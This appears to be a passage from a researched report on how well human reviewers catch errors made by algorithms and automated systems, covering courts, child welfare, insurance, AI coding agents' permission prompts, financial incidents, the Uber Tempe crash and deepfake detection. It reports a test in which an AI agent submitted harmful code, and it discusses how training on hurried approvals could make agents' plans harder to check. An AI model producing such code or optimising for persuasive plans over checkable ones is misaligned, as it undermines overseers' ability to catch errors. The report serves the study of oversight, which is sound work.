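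Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also notes that the sample is small. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably who is good. They also have to assume that judges follow the aim the law sets them. A judge who cares about keeping a parent at home would look unskilled by this measure, though the results were similar across different kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants.

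Working conditions may explain these results as much as the judges themselves do. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video link. They had little chance to get information that the algorithm lacked. Reviewers who can question people in person might do better.

A randomised trial in Wisconsin produced different results. A court showed the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of the preliminary data, suggested that the tool's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded in 2024 that showing the score did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have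 made them worse. Applying the 90 per cent figure to other courts would therefore be a mistake.

A judge who agrees with a recommendation has not necessarily weighed it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can presumably share the blame.

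People can also override recommendations more often for some groups than for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes earlier research in Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from it, which prevented some of the harm.

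### Child-welfare screening

The best field evidence that reviewers can recognise a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later being placed outside the home. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and only a supervisor can approve an exception.

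For a time, the system calculated some scores from wrong inputs, and nobody noticed. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, their 2020 paper, reports that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers' decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

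This result is an important exception to the pattern in laboratory studies. The workers were professionals doing their ordinary jobs and didn't know anyone would examine these cases. The fault also came close to an ideal experiment, because it changed the displayed score but not the family or the allegation.

The workers' own information probably made the difference. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a low score for an alarming call would have seemed odd. The bail judges had much less information to check the algorithm's answer against. An employer who wants to repeat the Allegheny result should therefore give reviewers evidence that the machine did not process, and time to use it.

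The study does not show that the workers' decisions were better for the children, because a "wrong" score was one that differed from the correctly calculated score, and even the correct score is only an estimate. The workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they did not catch all of them.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline in 2022. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Kentucky's judges had the same kind of discretion but widened the racial gap, which is a good reason to measure overrides by group in each place.

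### Loans and insurance claims

Lenders learn which of their loans go bad, so they ought to have excellent data on their reviewers, but little of it is public. In a randomised experiment with a car-loan company, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned about 10 per cent more profit than those underwritten by people, and had about 7 per cent fewer defaults. The experiment compared human underwriting with the algorithm's, so it did not measure how well people correct an algorithm's decisions.

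Most of what banks have published about reviewers is opinion. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 34 per cent of 230 US bank professionals picked automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. This was the most common answer, but a survey of concerns can't show how many bad loans reviewers approve.

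Health insurance has better evidence because a public auditor has re-examined the files. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of denials by the 15 largest private insurers in Medicare Advantage, which covers older and disabled Americans. Doctors and coding experts examined a random sample of 500 denials from one week in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and 18 per cent of the refusals to pay, were for requests that met the coverage rules. Most of the wrong refusals to pay came from manual reviewers overlooking a document or from errors in the insurers' software.

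In an earlier report, the inspector general found that these insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the denials that were appealed, but patients and doctors appealed only about 1 per cent of denials. People mainly appeal when they expect to win, so the reversal rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other denials were wrong. A random sample of all denials avoids this problem but costs more.

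Reports of reviews lasting a second or two should also be interpreted carefully. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker and colleagues at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That average came from internal spreadsheets and covers work done in batches, in which software picked out claims whose diagnosis did not match an approved list and a doctor then signed off the denials together. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

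Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests. That does not explain how a doctor could read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If the spreadsheets are accurate, doctors signed the denials without medically reviewing each case. The spreadsheets don't show how many denials were wrong. If the list was sound, most may have been correct, but the doctor's signature added nothing whether they were or not. According to the same report, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few of the errors would have been found.

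Review can also be so thorough that it takes up the time the machine saved. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, described a hypothetical case to American Banker in which a system prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. He suspects that firms have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

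An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask the user for permission before a step that could do damage. This makes the user a reviewer, who may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) repeats an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

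An approval rate of 97 per cent is as ambiguous as any other override rate, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The comparison with plans doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a user may reject a plan that contains no error if she would like a different design, whereas few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder.

The company therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The later rate was only slightly above the 3 per cent of all prompts that ordinary users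 refuse.

The test may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own code and could not lose anything they cared about. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the testers would have to be much less careful than ordinary users for the 13.6 per cent figure to be reassuring.

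The approval rate leaves out the many actions that run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

A second data set, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), follows users as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each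 step to watching for trouble, or, in the terms used here, from being in the loop to being on it.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people watched no more closely. The company's own model classified 32 per cent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many harmful actions went uninterrupted. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

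The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permission when the action fitted what they had asked for, and several wanted the agent confined to one folder. These are sensible tests, but they work only if the prompt shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but even a very attentive reviewer could not judge it without opening the script.

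### The argument about approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. The user is supposed to judge each of the agent's steps while doing her own work, but the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. After enough prompts she approves out of habit, which the paper and many developers call approval fatigue. She also loses skill, as Bainbridge warned.

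Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train AI systems partly on how people respond to them, which Bainbridge had no reason to consider when writing about industrial plants. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour smooth plans over plans that are easy to check. The next version will then be harder to oversee, and users will approve its plans even more readily.

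Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The behavior of Anthropic's testers is consistent with the claim about habit, and developers accept that claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential. For the loss of ability, they rely on other people's research, some of it only distantly related to the task, such as a study that measured the brain activity of people writing essays with a language model.

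One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The rise in interruptions among experienced users might be an early sign of adaptation. Better data on what those users miss would show whether it is.

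Teams that review finished code have a similar problem with volume. Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers in teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), while review time rose by 91 per cent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower for automated accounts.

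Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments per line because they are overwhelmed, because the code has improved, or because automated reviewers now make the comments people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues favour the first explanation and support it with quotes from staff at AI companies, including Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. To choose between these explanations, a project would need to compare the number of defects that reviewers let through with the number in earlier years.

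### Loss of skill

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's prediction of lost skill by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental skills that the automation normally replaced and that a reviewer needs most, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

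The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

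Something other than lost skill could have caused the fall. The "after" period came later for every doctor, so a change in the patients or in the number of examinations per day would look the same. The two periods also involved different patients, and nobody knows how many adenomas each group had. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose their skill. They may have kept it but concentrated less on days without the AI because they had come to expect its help. That would matter just as much to patients, but an employer would respond differently, since refresher training restores lost skill but may not improve attention. Following the same doctors after they stopped using the AI could help to distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

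The study raises a concern about what happens when the AI is down or wrong and the doctor has to manage alone. It is not evidence against using the AI during an examination, where randomised trials have generally found that it helps doctors detect more adenomas.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested the related worry that newcomers never acquire the skill. In their randomised experiment, 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who worked without one. Bodkin and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Programmers need to read and debug code to review an agent's work, but the experiment covered one short task, so it cannot show what happens over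 a career.

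## Investigations of failures that passed a human check

Counts of overrides and approvals rarely show what a reviewer was looking at when she let an error through. After a large loss or a death, investigators and courts can often find out, because they can demand emails, logs and video and reconstruct the failure minute by minute. They have done so in four well-known cases, three in finance and one on the road. In all four, the people responsible for checking had access to information that would have revealed the error. Some never looked at it, and others looked but did not understand it in time.

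### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC traced the loss to a software update that had reached only seven of eight servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the SEC's order, which settled the case, without admitting or denying its findings.

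The servers ran Knight's order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the switch set, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders were full.

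A second technician could easily have checked the work, since comparing eight servers takes far less skill than writing the code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the episode, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one, and nobody did it.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who opened an early one and understood it would have had over an hour to find the missed server. But the message might have been difficult to understand, because Power Peg had been out of use for nine years and the wording could easily be read as confirmation that it was safely switched off. Whether staff were careless to ignore the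 emails also depends on how many similar ones they received on mornings when nothing was wrong.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to customers' orders. The account had a limit of $2 million, and at the morning's average pace Knight's unwanted positions passed that limit in about a second. But the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, it lagged when trading was heavy, and it could not stop new orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

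Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The final loss was about $10 million per minute of trading. The staff were paying attention during the repair attempts, but they needed a rule telling them to disconnect the router before diagnosing it, and Knight had not written one.

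### Three approvals of the Revlon payment

Three people checked Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, whereas nobody checked Knight's update. On 11 August 2020 the bank, which administered a loan to Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $894 million, which repaid the loan in full three years early. Jesse Furman, the federal judge in New York who tried the lawsuit over the money, explained in his 2021 opinion how this happened.

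A few lenders were leaving the loan that day, and the bank's software, Flexcube, had no easy way to pay them off while keeping the other lenders in it. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and tried to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. To do that, a user had to enter the wash account's number in three fields: principal, front and fund. The maker filled in only the principal field. The checker, who worked for an outside contractor in India, as the maker did, thought that was enough. So did the approver, a senior Citibank manager in the United States, who replied by email that the payment looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

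Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give an amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the same warning would have appeared if the staff had filled in all three fields correctly. It could not help them tell whether they had made a mistake, so it would be wrong to count this as a case of people ignoring good advice.

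All three could have caught the mistake by checking the software's manual, which listed the three fields. None had a reason to open it, because each believed he already knew the answer and his colleagues agreed. Someone who knew nothing about Flexcube might have done better by asking how much money was about to leave the bank and comparing that amount with $7.8 million.

The payment went through, and Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million. Furman first ruled for the firms. They had received what Revlon owed them, to the cent, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that a bank like Citibank had made such a mistake. The bank's good record discouraged the recipients from questioning the payment, much as a machine's reliability discourages reviewers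 from questioning its output. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten firms that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### A warning box with 711 messages

The Revlon staff received one vague warning, but on 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the same banking group's securities firm in London, received 711 warnings at once. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account.

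The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

The trader did check the size before continuing. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down that morning, and the system used −1 for the missing price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. The error was bound to pass this check because the field only repeated the number the trader had just typed, with a minus sign that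 must have been easy to overlook on a sale. When programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed a defect, most of them had relied on the same kind of check.

Then the box with the 711 messages appeared. It displayed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down. Most of the messages concerned single stocks. One at the bottom of the list concerned the whole basket, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing market data, that message showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings instead of cancelling everything.

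Hard blocks removed 58 of the 349 orders. The trader then saw a second box showing the total value of the remaining 291, about $196 billion, and clicked OK to confirm them. This is the hardest step to excuse, because the box was short and the total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by Linklaters, a law firm that advises banks, suggests that the design of the first box may have got traders into the habit of clicking through without reading. That is plausible, but testing it would require figures on how often traders had dismissed the box on ordinary days.

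The table follows the basket through the firm's systems, using the FCA's figures, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
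| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Linklaters credits automated systems with blocking 95 per cent of the basket, and the table supports that. The remaining $24.6 billion would still have been a ruinous order. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares because the trading algorithm was designed to spread sales over the whole day. This gave the bank time to stop the order, whereas the speed of trading had ruined Knight. Citigroup still lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

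Citigroup also assigned staff to watch for such orders. The desk that usually did this was on scheduled leave, and eight minutes before the trade it had handed over to a desk that normally watched orders from outside clients. The covering desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and did not act on them. Its staff did not suspect their own firm and were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why European shares were falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

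At 9:07, eleven minutes after confirming the order, the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown that the desk would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose in price. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing fast. The trader went back to the order screen, found the error and cancelled the basket at 9:10, after several attempts.

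The trader who had accepted a total of $196 billion noticed a discrepancy of less than $2 billion a few minutes later. The trader was now looking for a particular number, which the risk screen calculated from completed trades rather than from what the trader had typed. Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they know roughly what the answer should be and get their information from a source the error has not affected.

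The most effective safeguard would have been a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have cancelled the whole order without relying on anyone's vigilance. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank had never installed it in London. The PRA had been criticising the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, staff overlooked an alert about a rejected sell order until the market closed, which cost $2.7 million. The system had listed its alerts without ranking them by size or urgency.

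### The Uber test car in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, combined the car's data with video of the operator's face. The table gives the sequence of events from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

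| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
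| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Operator takes control | Starts to steer |

The software had almost six seconds to predict Herzberg's path but could not. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

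Uber had also deliberately limited the car's emergency braking. If the system detected a need for hard braking, it waited one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system was not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact. Uber had accepted more missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms and was relying on the operator to catch the misses. But the system did not alert her when the one-second wait began, so she had to notice every such hazard by herself.

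The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep the Volvo's braking available. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

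The NTSB concluded that a careful operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. If the operator had seen Herzberg then and taken as long as 2.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled about 164 feet before she braked. At the braking rate Tempe police estimated for that road, it would have stopped in another 73 feet, just short of Herzberg.

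The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. This went beyond the drifting attention of Mackworth's servicemen, and it broke Uber's rules, which required her to watch the road with her hands close to the wheel and her foot above the brake. But the NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised that risk or guarded against it. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings to check whether they were following the rules.

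Less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two, according to Fortune. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, so a second operator might not have spotted Herzberg any sooner. But few people would watch television for 19 minutes at work with a colleague beside them. Uber had given up the deterrent effect that banks get from maker-checker, which on this evidence it needed more than a second person watching the road.

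### The moral crumple zone

People like this operator can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In her 2019 definition, quoted by The Straits Times, a person in a complex automated system comes, by accident or by design, to bear most of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

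The legal outcome of the Tempe crash fits this description well. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Engineers had designed the one-second wait and managers had removed the second operator, but prosecutors charged only her. Uber did reach a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

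The NTSB's findings fit less well. The agency does not assign legal fault, and although its statement of probable cause starts with the operator's failure to watch the road, it also cites Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. The full report gives a much broader view of responsibility than the criminal case does.

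Elish's idea of the crumple zone is most persuasive when the person had little real control, but this operator could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, so she deserved some of the blame. The better criticism is that the same arrangement could have ruined a much more careful person. In the test-track experiments, even some drivers who were watching the road hit the obstacle. If an operator like that had struck Herzberg, in the same job and with the same second of no warning, prosecutors might have been just as inclined to start with her.

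In the financial cases, regulators penalized the firms. Knight paid $12 million to settle with the SEC under the market access rule. Citigroup's securities firm paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA, which called the trader's slip the immediate cause but fined the firm for its controls. Trading rules make the firm responsible for stopping bad orders, while criminal driving law places responsibility first on the driver. Who takes the blame therefore depends partly on where the law places the duty. The technician and the trader may still have faced consequences from their firms.

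### The errors that nobody investigates

Officials investigated these four cases because something had gone badly wrong, and if the checks had worked, there would have been nothing to investigate. We therefore can't tell from them how often human review works. Suppose that reviewers at many firms face 1,000 dangerous errors and catch 990. The other ten cause disasters, and investigators write ten reports, each describing a human check that failed. If the reviewers had caught only 500, there would be more reports, but every one would still describe a failed check.

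Investigations are much better evidence about how a check fails and what would have prevented a particular loss. It is close to certain, for example, that a $4 billion hard block would have stopped a $444 billion basket, whatever the trader was thinking. Conclusions about people are weaker, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one email or number that mattered, while the employee saw it among many others. It is reasonable to claim that somebody would have read Knight's emails if the firm had labelled them as alerts, but Citigroup's monitoring desk received alerts and did not act.

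Successful checks leave much less evidence than failed ones. A checker who corrects a payment may leave only a line in a log, and her employer has little reason to publish it. The best-known catch comes from Soviet air defence. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellite system had apparently misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

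Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Like the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, he could compare the system's output with information it had not used. But if the launches had been real, dismissing the alarm would have meant missing a nuclear attack. He later said he had been far from certain.

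Petrov's case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He could not order a nuclear strike, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, and many of the details come from interviews he gave years later. He said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm.

In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a software maintainer rejected harmful code that an AI agent had submitted.

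Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024, according to leaked information that the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. An employee was entering the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete. Neither this employee nor the colleague who checked the entry noticed that the zeros were still there. About 90 minutes after the payment went through, a third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry some hours later, and no money left the bank.

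Like the trader in 2022, the third employee caught the error by looking at its effect on a balance rather than at the form where the mistake was made. The amount was many times larger than the bank, which must have made the error easier to notice. A mistaken credit of $81,000 might have stayed in the account much longer. Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. Still, a person did catch the error, and only because the bank had a later check that did not depend on the first two.

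The newspaper also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In each case, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. A bank could use counts like these to calculate a catch rate, which investigations lack, because it would eventually learn of almost every error this large that its staff had missed. To tell how much its reviewers had contributed, it would also have to record whether a person or an automatic control made each catch, and at which step.

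## Experiments on recognising synthetic voices, faces and video

Synthetic media, or deepfakes, are audio, images, video or documents made or altered with AI to pass for genuine. The Citigroup trader and the staff who approved the Revlon payment had to judge whether a number was right, but a clerk who gets a call from someone who sounds like the finance director, asking for an urgent transfer, must first decide whether the caller is genuine. The clerk can err by accepting a fake or by rejecting a genuine request. Many studies report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how often people made each mistake.

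### The average across studies

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2 to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8 to 66.6% |
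| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1 to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4 to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9 to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50 per cent, so none of the averages is clearly better than guessing, though that doesn't mean people always guess. With this many participants, such wide intervals mostly reflect differences between the studies' results, probably because some fakes are much better than others. *Is this real?*, which compares people with detection software, cites video studies with average accuracies from 58 to 89 per cent. Diel and colleagues last searched for studies in October 2024, so their averages describe older fakes.

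### Faces

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 program that generates portraits of non-existent people. They matched these with 400 real photographs by age, race, gender and general appearance. The 315 participants saw one face at a time and correctly identified it as real or synthetic 48.2 per cent of the time. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that each participant judged 128 faces, and that another 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7 per cent more trustworthy than the real ones.

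An AI-generated face of a person who does not exist can help a fraudster invent a supplier or a job applicant, but impersonating a finance director requires an image of that director. Employees who know the director's face may still be fooled. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that AI images of people whose faces the viewers knew also passed as photographs.

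Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on fake faces from five generators, ranging from StyleGAN2, which is now old, to the one OpenAI offered through GPT-5 in 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer generators were not always harder to spot. Each generator had its own faults. More than half of the faces the researchers sampled from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, had unnaturally smooth skin. Malformed teeth appeared in faces from all three of the older programs but in none of GPT-5's. Because a fraudster can choose the generator, a company should worry more about the hardest fakes than about the average.

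### Voices

In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played English or Mandarin speech to 529 people. About half of them heard 20 clips one at a time, roughly ten of which were fake. They caught 73 per cent of the fakes but also labelled 32 per cent of the genuine clips as fake. People who replayed the clips more often, or took longer over the task, did no better. The other participants picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time, but they heard it alongside a genuine version of the same sentence, which a clerk on the telephone would not have.

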